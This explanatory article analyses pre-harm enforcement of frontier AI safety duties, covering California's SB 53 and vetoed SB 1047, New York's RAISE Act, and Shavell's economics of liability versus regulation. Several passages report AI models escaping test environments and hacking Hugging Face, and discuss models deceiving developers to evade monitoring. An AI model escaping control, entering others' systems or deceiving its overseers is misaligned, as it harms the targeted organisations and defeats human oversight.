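# Pre-harm enforcement of AI safety duties: penalising developers for missing safeguards before anyone is hurt

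## What enforcing a safety duty before harm means

Pre-harm enforcement is legal action against a company that has breached a safety duty, whether or not the breach has hurt anyone yet. The practice is long established outside AI. The economist Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) gives the example of a hotel that operates without the sprinklers a safety rule requires. The state fines the hotel even if no fire ever breaks out. In AI, the duties fall on the companies that train the most capable models. California has had a statute of this kind in force since January 2026, and comparable laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Members of Congress have also proposed federal duties, but none of those proposals has become law, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*.

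In a hypothetical case, a company trains a powerful model and publishes a plan promising that, before release, specialists will test whether the model can break into a power grid's control systems on its own. When the release runs late, a manager drops the test. Four months after the model goes on sale, an extortion gang gives it a target and leaves it to work unsupervised. A region loses power for nine days, and sixty people die.

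Now suppose everything is the same up to the day of the sale, but no gang ever has the idea. After a year the company replaces the model with a newer one, and nobody outside the company learns that the test never took place.

The manager skipped the same test in both cases. After the blackout, the families of the dead can sue for compensation, but they would have to persuade a court that the missing test contributed to the deaths. That could be hard, because the specialists might have found nothing. If there is no blackout, nobody can sue, because tort law, the branch of law under which injured people claim compensation, requires an injury. Only the state could act then, and only if a statute made skipping the test a violation in itself.

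Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the state does not have to show harm. The state can seek the same penalty after the blackout, so "pre-harm" describes what it has to prove and has little to do with when it sues. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the section does not specify whether sixty deaths make a skipped test a more severe violation.

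### Which developers, which plans, which harms

The statute behind that penalty is SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, though those below the revenue threshold must still report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. New York's legislators copied both definitions almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

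A safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework" in SB 53, is a developer's written account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow one, and review it every year. The plan must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. The statute sets these topics, but the company largely chooses what to promise under each.

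SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A chatbot whose bad medical advice kills one patient falls well outside this definition. On a plain reading, the invented blackout would also fall outside it if the gang had steered the model through the attack step by step, because the model would then have been acting with meaningful human oversight.

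### Duty, trigger, enforcer, sanction

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, sorts methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the stage at which enforcers intervene, and who they are. Any law that enforces a safety duty before harm has these three parts, plus the duty itself.

The duty is what the developer must do or avoid doing. Most duties in frontier AI statutes are safety-process duties, which require steps that lower risk, such as running tests, guarding model weights and reporting incidents. They differ from a duty not to cause harm because a company can breach one without harming anyone, or comply with all of them and still cause a disaster.

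A sanction's trigger is the event that must occur before anyone can ask a court to impose it. A law has a harm trigger if its penalty is available only once a breach has caused harm or is about to cause it.

California and New York let few parties enforce their AI safety laws. In California, only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue for the SB 53 penalty. New York also relies on its attorney general and expressly gives private citizens no right to sue, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator can also impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, but only when a developer fails to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information. By contrast, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1798.47*, which concerns government agencies' handling of personal records,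 lets the attorney general, any district attorney or any individual ask a court to stop a violation.

Courts can impose several kinds of sanction. Damages are money a defendant pays to the person it injured, and that person or their family brings the case. A civil penalty is money a defendant pays to the state for breaking a law. A public official sues for it and does not have to show that anyone was hurt. A criminal fine also goes to the state, but a prosecutor must first prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. California and New York both chose civil penalties for their frontier AI duties. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

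The fourth sanction is the injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Shavell classes injunctions as a private remedy, such as a neighbour might seek against the owner of ferocious dogs, but legislatures often let public officials seek them too. An injunction can come before a breach, while a penalty has to wait for one. A California energy statute requires the attorney general, at the request of the state's energy commission, to seek a court order when a violation "is threatening to take place" and amounts to an emergency for public health or safety. If an employee in the invented case had warned the attorney general a week before release that the company was about to skip the test, an injunction under a comparable power could have delayed the release until the specialists had done their work.

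Licensing comes even earlier. In Shavell's example, a state refuses to let a nuclear plant operate. This also prevents harm, but it is a different kind of law because the applicant has breached no duty and the state has nothing to punish.

### How much has to go wrong first

Legislators can allow enforcement to begin at any of several points between a missed precaution and a catastrophe. The table shows the invented case at five of these points.

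| Trigger | What the enforcer has to show | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach | The developer broke a duty | The manager drops the test |
| False statement about safety | The developer misled people about a risk or a precaution | The company announces that the model passed |
| Breach that creates imminent risk | A breach, and serious danger close at hand | The gang has the model and has picked its target |
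| Near miss | Safeguards failed, but the serious harm did not follow | The model gets into the grid and an operator cuts the connection in time |
| Actual harm | A breach, and injury or damage that it caused | The region goes dark |

Every row but the last is pre-harm. The term covers both a company that forgets to post a document and a company whose model is already inside a power grid, so two people can both favour pre-harm enforcement and still disagree about nearly everything that matters to a developer. The rows also don't strictly follow the level of danger. A developer can lie about a test on a model that turns out to be harmless, and the danger from a near miss may have passed before any official hears about it.

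SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its safety plan, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow the plan. A developer can commit any of these breaches without anyone being injured.

The statute covers near misses only indirectly, through the duty to report. Three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and a large developer that fails to do so faces a penalty. The incident itself carries no penalty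 unless another breach led to it. If a model escapes its developer's control but injures nobody, does no catastrophic damage and deceives no one, it meets none of the four definitions, so the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

Real events can be hard to place on the scale. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an offline testing space, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The attack did no serious damage, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, a report of an interview with California's attorney general. It was a near miss compared with a mass-casualty event, but it did actual, though limited, harm to Hugging Face, whose systems the models entered without permission. Whether a harm trigger would cover such a case depends on which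 harm the drafters had in mind, and a statute that refers only to "harm" leaves a court to decide. California sued OpenAI in November under older, general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks injunctions and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and no court has yet ruled on the claims, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports.

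A single statute can also use different triggers for different sanctions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have let the attorney general seek an injunction over any violation, but seek a penalty for a developer's safety failings only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. In the version of the invented case where nothing happens, the company would probably have owed no penalty, but a court could still have ordered it to run the test.

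How useful that power is depends on how readily courts would use it. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, writing for a group that backed the bill, says that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls "high but reachable when truly necessary". If he is right, an injunction over a skipped test could be hard to win, because the attorney general would need evidence that the model is dangerous, and the best evidence might well have been the result of that test.

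### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "pre-harm enforcement" became common in AI policy during the dispute over California's SB 1047. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024), an AI developer that the bill would have covered, wrote to the chair of the state Assembly's appropriations committee to object to "broad pre-harm enforcement". The company meant the state's power, under the draft at the time, to sue developers for large penalties over the content of their safety plans even if no harm had occurred. It wanted the bill to rely instead on "deterrence", meaning holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes.

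That contrast is a little misleading. In Shavell's account, a fine for missing sprinklers is also deterrence, because the threat of it gives hotel owners a reason to install them. Anthropic and the bill's drafters disagreed about which event should trigger the penalty.

Anthropic did not want to abolish pre-harm enforcement either. The summary in its letter would have limited such enforcement to honesty and transparency, but the letter's detailed amendments allow it in three situations: when a company fails to develop, publish or implement a plan, when it makes materially false statements about the plan, and when there is an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. These situations cover most of the upper half of the table. The amendments would have allowed enforcement against a company that ignored its plan, but not against one that followed a weak plan.

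The drafters narrowed the bill in August. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but listed the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm as a remaining form of pre-harm enforcement and "a vector for overreach". By September, people outside the two sides were also using the term. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), an overview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used it without explanation, reporting that some advocates counted the narrowing of pre-harm enforcement among the changes that had watered down the bill.

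## How California's SB 1047 tied penalties to harm

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions between then and early September. Section 22606, the enforcement clause, set out what California's attorney general could sue for. Early drafts let the state collect a penalty for any violation but required harm, or imminent danger, before a court could issue an injunction. The final bill dropped that condition for injunctions and applied it to the main penalty instead.

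### The duties behind the clause

The final text, which both houses passed at the end of August 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power, and to some expensively fine-tuned versions of them. No such model existed when legislators were debating the bill. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

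The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included deaths or losses on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

Under the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, a developer had to protect a model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan, all before training began. The plan, which the bill called a safety and security protocol, had to describe a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and carry out the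 plan "as written", so skipping a promised test would have been a violation in itself.

The shutdown duty covered only copies of a model under the developer's control. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that an earlier draft would hold developers responsible for uses of openly released models that they could not control. The privacy committee narrowed the definition of a shutdown in June.

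Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year, and a senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

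The bill required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. The theft of model weights, the failure of an important control, or a model doing something no user had requested counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

### Penalties for any violation, injunctions only after harm

The enforcement clause was most aggressive in the bill's original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It required the attorney general to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. A court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. The state did not have to show that the violation had hurt or endangered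 anyone.

Injunctions were harder to get. The court could grant one only "in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". This seems backwards, since lawyers usually think of injunctions as preventive and penalties as punishment. The drafters probably set this higher bar because they had drastic injunctions in mind. The clause named deletion of the model and its weights as one possible order, and a company that wins on appeal can recover a fine more easily than a deleted model.

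By June 5, the California Legislature's text had softened the clause. The attorney general could sue but no longer had to. The penalty became a share of the cost of the computing power used in training, priced at average market rates for cloud computing, and courts could not impose it for violations before 2026. The text also specified the harm that would justify an injunction: death or bodily harm, damage to property, theft, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety, though the penalty still applied to any violation.

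In the privacy committee's analysis from that month, the harm condition applies to damages and shutdown orders as well as injunctions, but the June 5 text attaches it only to the paragraph on injunctions and similar orders. On either reading, the state could collect the penalty without showing harm.

Early drafts also required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so an officer who knowingly signed a false certificate risked prosecution even if the model caused no harm.

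### What changed in August

Wiener agreed to rework the enforcement scheme as the bill moved through the Assembly, and announced the amendments in mid-August. They were meant to make the bill more palatable to Silicon Valley, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic's July letter was one cause, and Crouse (2024) credited the company in the headline *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, attributed the new limit on penalties to concerns about "premature enforcement". He presented it as a change to the existing draft, which suggests that the two versions between June 5 and August had not made the penalty conditional on harm.

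| | Text of June 5, 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| When a developer could owe the compute-based penalty | After any violation | After a violation that causes death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that constitutes "an imminent risk or threat to public safety" |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for a later violation | The same |
| When a court could grant an injunction | Only in response to death, bodily harm, property damage, theft, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | After any violation, subject to the courts' ordinary rules |
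| Drastic orders named in the clause | Deletion of the model, full shutdown | None |
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" against dangerous capabilities or critical harms | "Reasonable care" to avoid a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Annual compliance document | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no new criminal liability |

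The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care altered what the state would have to prove about a weak safety plan. Reasonable assurance depends on how confident anyone can be that a developer who follows the plan will not produce a dangerous model. The privacy committee's draft specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty, but it still required a degree of confidence that the science of testing might not support. Reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct, specifically whether it did what a reasonable person would have done in its position, which is also the usual test in negligence cases. A developer could take reasonable care and still not know whether its model was dangerous, in which case it could not give reasonable assurance.

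The final clause listed four considerations for judging a developer's care, none of them conclusive: the quality of its plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Comparing plans has a weakness, because a poor plan looks normal if every developer tests poorly.

The softer "reasonable care" standard did not apply to the duty to carry out the plan as written, though, so a company that skipped a promised test could not have defended itself by arguing that its competitors were just as careless.

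### What the state could still do before anyone was hurt

The August amendments to SB 1047 would still have let California act, and even seek penalties, before an AI model caused harm, although they are often summarised as ruling this out.

The compute-based penalty applied to a violation that constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If a developer knew that thieves were about to copy its model's weights and left the weights unprotected, the attorney general could plausibly have sought the full 10 percent before the thieves used the model. The bill did not define "imminent risk or threat", so it is uncertain how much further this power reached. "Imminent" may apply to both "risk" and "threat", or it may apply only to "risk", in which case a threat that was not imminent would be enough. The violation itself also had to constitute the risk or threat, and a court might have hesitated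 to find that a missing document or test did so.

The clause also did not require harm for an injunction, though the courts' usual requirement of threatened irreparable injury still applied. The final text no longer mentioned deletion or shutdown, but it did not rule them out, because it allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate".

Some smaller penalties survived with no harm condition at all:

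- **Operators of large computing clusters** could owe a penalty for failing to carry out the checks the bill required on customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.
- **Auditors** could owe one for breaking the auditing rules intentionally or recklessly.
- **Companies that retaliated against whistleblowers** could owe the penalty that California's Labor Code already set.

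Penalties for cluster operators and auditors were capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. A developer's penalty could be much larger, up to $10 million for a first violation if the model cost $100 million in computing power.

Even where the amended bill tied the penalty to harm, the harm could be fairly minor. The developer's duties concerned critical harms, such as mass casualties or $500 million losses, but the penalty clause required only bodily harm to one person, damage to property or a theft. A violation that led to a modest hack could therefore have cost a developer a tenth of what it spent on training.

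### One skipped test under both versions

Suppose the company in the invented blackout case spent $200 million on computing power. In 2026 the manager drops the promised test, and nothing goes wrong. An employee later tells the attorney general about the dropped test.

Under the June text, the company has breached its duty to carry out its safety plan, and the attorney general can sue for up to $20 million, or up to $60 million if the company does it again. The state does not have to prove that the model was dangerous. However, the court cannot grant an injunction ordering the company to run the test, because there has been no harm and may be no imminent risk. The state might seek the order under the clause's separate provision for "other relief", but a judge could reasonably object that this would make the limit on injunctions pointless.

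Under the final text, the company probably owes no compute-based penalty, but a court can order it to run the test if the state shows a threat of irreparable injury. If the test then finds nothing, the company has paid for a test it should have run anyway, its own legal fees, and possibly the state's.

This weakens deterrence. Under the June text, a manager deciding whether to drop the test has to consider a $20 million penalty that applies however the model turns out. Under the final text, the manager can expect the penalty to apply probably only if the model turns out to be dangerous, and otherwise the worst likely outcome is an order to do the work late. The final text is better for someone whose main concern is the model already on sale, because a court can step in before anyone is hurt.

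If the auditor had recklessly failed to report that the company had skipped the test, the state could have penalised the auditor without showing harm, even though the company might have owed nothing.

### The removal of the Frontier Model Division

The August amendments also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have reviewed developers' annual certificates and advised the attorney general on potential violations. The division would also have issued safety guidance and accredited auditors, and fees from developers would have funded it. Calvin says the drafters removed it in response to worries about "excessive institutional overhead".

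Some of the division's work went to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department. The agency would have updated the computing threshold, issued guidance and written binding rules for auditors, overseen by a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine. The final text did not replace the division's role as adviser to the attorney general, but developers would have had to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports, and the attorney general could have asked for the full versions.

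Publishing the plans would have let researchers and journalists look for weak ones, which the earlier drafts did not allow. But a published plan does not show whether the company followed it. To find that out, the attorney general would have had to rely mostly on auditors the developers hired, officers' own statements and whistleblowers.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The privacy committee lists the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, among the bill's opponents. Several of the largest AI developers also fought it fiercely, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

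The industry also raised objections unrelated to when the state could sue. The Chamber of Commerce objected to an early provision that exempted models without dangerous capabilities, because developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when they could not yet test it. The committee agreed that the provision was confusing and deleted it, so every developer of a covered model had to meet the full set of duties.

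The amendments did not win over most opponents. The bill still passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, and he argued that this could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do.

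None of these reasons concerned the harm trigger. Newsom did not say that the state would be able to sue too early or too late, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which also suggests that penalties without harm were not the obstacle. SB 53's penalties do not depend on harm, although the maximum is far lower. SB 53 also has a computing threshold, so he cannot have been completely opposed to selecting by size.

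### The September 2026 executive order

On September 18, 2026, after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety. The order required state agencies to consult experts and recommend changes to the law by November 16. CalMatters reported that some of the measures officials were asked to consider came from the bill Newsom had vetoed. The order did not impose those measures on developers.

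Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the changes that the agencies had to consider. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent organisation would test regularly. This closely resembles SB 1047's shutdown duty, but adds the outside check. Other changes would have independent organisations verify developers' safety plans and risk assessments, and place inspectors in developers' labs. SB 1047 required an annual audit but no permanent outside presence. The order also called for widening the definition of the safety incidents that developers must report to include loss-of-control events such as the attack on Hugging Face.

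According to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*, the state published an 85-page report in November, and Newsom said in December that he was planning another order to help agencies prepare for AI safety bills before they pass.

The changes listed in the September order do not include the compute-based penalty or any new rule about when the attorney general can sue. But the wider incident definition would extend pre-harm enforcement if legislators wrote it into SB 53, because a large developer that concealed a model's harmless escape could then be penalised under that law for failing to report it. To enforce a kill-switch requirement against a developer that had not promised a kill switch in its own safety plan, legislators would also have to add a penalty for not having one and decide whether that penalty should apply only after harm occurs.

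## The economic case for and against acting before harm

California's legislators moved SB 1047's harm condition from injunctions to penalties as part of a political bargain. Economists had already spent decades debating whether a state should rely on ex post liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it happens, or on safety regulation, which the state enforces before harm. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, final version 1984), Shavell compared the two on four factors: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

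The four factors do not all support the same approach to frontier AI. Developers' limited ability to pay damages is the strongest economic reason to act before harm, and the cost of enforcement is the strongest reason to wait.

### Who knows more about the risk

Liability leaves the decision about how careful to be with the person who has the information about the risk. Someone who chops down a tree in their own backyard, for example, knows better than any official how likely it is to hit the neighbour's garage. This example comes from a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A regulator who cannot see each person's circumstances has to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for people who pose little risk and too lax for people who pose a lot. Regulators do better when the danger is obvious, as with explosives in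 a tunnel, or when judging it takes medical or ecological expertise that most companies lack.

Frontier developers built the models and run many of the tests, so their claim to know best which safeguards work is of some weight as an argument against the state writing detailed technical rules. It has much less weight when the state enforces a plan the developer wrote, because an official then needs to know only whether the company did what it promised.

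A company can also know its safeguards without knowing how much harm its models could cause. Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior" of their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A government may have relevant information that no company has, such as intelligence about who is trying to build a biological weapon and where they are stuck. In an extension of the companion paper, Shavell assumes that only the regulator can observe a certain part of the potential harm. If companies underestimate that part, they take too little care even when they expect to pay for all the harm they cause, and a safety standard can correct this. If they overestimate it, liability alone can lead them to take more than enough care, in which case the standard is useless.

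### Harm too large to pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause. The threat of a lawsuit then gives it too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A precaution costing $200 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected harm to $100 million. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $900 million a year, which is more than it costs, so the developer ought to take it.

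But suppose the developer can pay at most $50 billion. Its expected payout is then $50 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it. The precaution saves the company $45 million and costs it $200 million, so a company that cares only about money skips it, even if everyone there understands the risk. An expected fine of more than $155 million for skipping the precaution would make taking it the cheaper choice.

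Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, doubt that this problem explains much real regulation. They point out that it applies best to small firms, yet governments often regulate large corporations with plenty of money and access to insurance. This objection is serious for frontier AI because some developers are now enormous.

A ceiling of $50 billion was realistic not long ago. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put OpenAI's investor funds at roughly $60 billion in 2025. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company expected to raise another $84.6 billion after fees from the share sale and a private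 placement. That would bring its total to about $216 billion. The table applies the example to these amounts.

| Most the company can lose | Liability the precaution avoids each year | Worth $200 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $45 million | No |
| $131 billion | $118 million | No |
| $216 billion | $194 million | No, but only just |
| $1 trillion or more | $900 million | Yes |

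The last row matters because a company's owners can lose more than its cash. If a judgment bankrupts the company, their shares also become worthless. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and Observer reports that the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of that range. Shareholders with that much at stake would want the company to take the precaution. For a $1 trillion harm and a company of this size, the judgment-proof problem nearly disappears, at least in theory.

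Liability after an accident gives owners too little reason to take precautions when the harm would exceed what the developer is worth. If a developer is worth $1 trillion and an accident would cost $10 trillion, a precaution worth $9 billion a year to society is worth only about $900 million a year to the owners, so they would reject it if it cost $2 billion. The owners also gain nothing from making a disaster smaller if it would bankrupt the company anyway. The problem gets worse if the share price falls. A developer worth $1 trillion this year may be worth a fifth of that when it decides whether to run a test, and some of its competitors are already worth far less.

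Deterring the company is also easier than compensating the victims. If a developer goes bankrupt, its shares are worth nothing to the people it has injured, who would have to share its remaining assets with its other creditors. Anthropic might have many other creditors, since it has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027.

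### Whether anyone would sue

A company has even less incentive to take care if it might escape a lawsuit. In Shavell's account, it takes as much care as if the harm were the actual harm or its own assets, whichever is smaller, multiplied by the chance that someone sues. If that chance is one half, the $45 million in the example falls to $22.5 million.

Shavell gives several reasons why victims might not sue. They may be unable to trace the harm to its source, as with a cancer that could have come from a workplace or from natural causes. The harm may take decades to appear, or it may be spread across so many people that none of them loses enough to make suing worthwhile. Some harms from AI are both hard to trace and widely spread. If a model helps criminals steal $40 each from a million people, few victims will learn which model was used, and even fewer will hire a lawyer.

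California's SB 53, however, concerns catastrophes, which would attract many investigators and lawyers. So the chance that a developer will escape suit is a better argument for regulating everyday harms from AI than for the frontier statutes. The remaining argument for those statutes is that a suit would be hard to win, as in the hypothetical blackout case. After the very worst catastrophes, there might be no working court to hear one.

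### Liability and regulation together

States do not have to choose one tool, and Shavell's companion paper is mainly about what happens when they use both. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society wants the company to choose the *x* that minimises

*x + p(x)h*.

A company that faces only liability minimises

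*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*,

where *y* is its assets and *q* is the chance that someone sues. Whenever *q* is below 1 or the harm exceeds the assets, it spends too little. A regulator working alone does not know each company's *h*, so the best it can do is to require the care that would suit a company posing the average risk.

When regulation and liability both apply, each company spends either what the standard requires or what fear of lawsuits would make it spend anyway, whichever is larger. Shavell gives an example in which the possible harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. With regulation alone, the best standard is $86.12 of care per company. The table shows how the best standard changes with the strength of liability.

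| Company's assets | Chance of suit | Better tool if the state can use only one | Best standard if it uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top row, the standard affects only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The rest already spend more than $70 because they fear being sued, so the regulator can set a low standard and avoid burdening the safest companies. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to make any company do more than the standard requires, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

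Catastrophic harm from AI seems to belong in the bottom row, since it could be many times a developer's assets. But the same developer can also cause a $5 million harm, which lawsuits handle well. Each company in Shavell's model has only one possible size of accident. For a company with many possible sizes, the natural reading is that the law should rely mainly on liability for ordinary harms and mainly on regulation for catastrophes.

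Shavell also assumes that a company must meet the standard to operate. He says imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis, but that cannot be true at every level of enforcement. A company would not buy a $200 million precaution just to avoid SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They leave out bankruptcy and assume that every accident can lead to a claim. In their model, the problem arises because the company does not know how much care a court will demand. They study negligence, the rule under which a company pays only if it took less care than the law required.

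If a developer knows that courts require ten weeks of testing, it has a strong reason to complete the tenth, which takes it from certain liability to none. It may even test for eleven weeks to be safe. But if a court might require anything from two weeks to a year, a tenth week barely changes the odds of losing, and the developer is likely to stop early. Kolstad and colleagues prove that enough uncertainty always leads to too little care, and that a small amount leads to too much. Their example of great uncertainty is a new technology, genetic engineering. Frontier AI is in the same position, because courts have hardly begun to decide what reasonable care means for a developer.

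In their model, a regulatory minimum helps because it rules out the lowest standards a court might have applied. The company now expects the court to demand more, so it takes more care, often more than the minimum requires. They therefore conclude, counterintuitively, that when negligence law also applies, the regulator should generally set the minimum below the level of care that is best for society, because companies would take too much care if the minimum were set at that level.

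Regulation and liability are therefore complements when liability alone produces too little care, but if liability already produces too much, adding any minimum standard makes things worse. The paper also suggests using regulation alone where a successful lawsuit is practically impossible, as might happen with a harm so new that its consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic.

### The cost of checking before anything happens

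The best economic argument for waiting until harm occurs is that it costs less. Shavell remarked in the companion paper that the state bears the cost of liability only when harm occurs, but has to pay for regulation regardless. He later developed the point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Even when negligence and regulation require the same precautions, a regulator has to examine companies that have harmed nobody, while a court examines only the few that have caused harm. If the threat of being examined in court is enough to make companies take those precautions, society gets the same safety for less money. Courts can also examine each case more closely because they have fewer of them.

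Suppose it costs $10 million to establish whether the developer in the trillion-dollar example has taken its precaution. Inspecting every year would cost $10 million a year. Under a negligence rule, a court would check only after a disaster, which happens once in 1,000 years without the precaution, so the average cost would be $10,000 a year.

The saving in dollars is greater when the harm is rare, but it matters less. It can never exceed the $10 million cost of the inspection, while society loses $700 million a year, net of the cost of the precaution, if the developer skips the precaution. The cheaper system is worth having only if it works, and this developer cannot pay for the harm. A negligence rule gives it a slightly stronger incentive than calculated earlier, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The precaution therefore saves it the full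 $50 million in expected liability, not just $45 million, but that is still far less than the $200 million the precaution costs.

Developers also learn little from lawsuits when disasters are rare. A delivery company that trains its drivers badly will have crashes within months, and it and its competitors will learn from the lawsuits what courts expect. But a developer that skips the precaution has a 99 percent chance of getting through the next ten years without the disaster. Until the disaster happens, the developer will look as safe as a careful competitor and more profitable. And if money can't repair the harm, courts will first examine a developer's conduct too late to protect the people the rule was for.

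There are also few frontier developers to inspect, since SB 53's main duties fall only on the largest ones. Enforcement should therefore be less expensive than inspecting every restaurant in a state.

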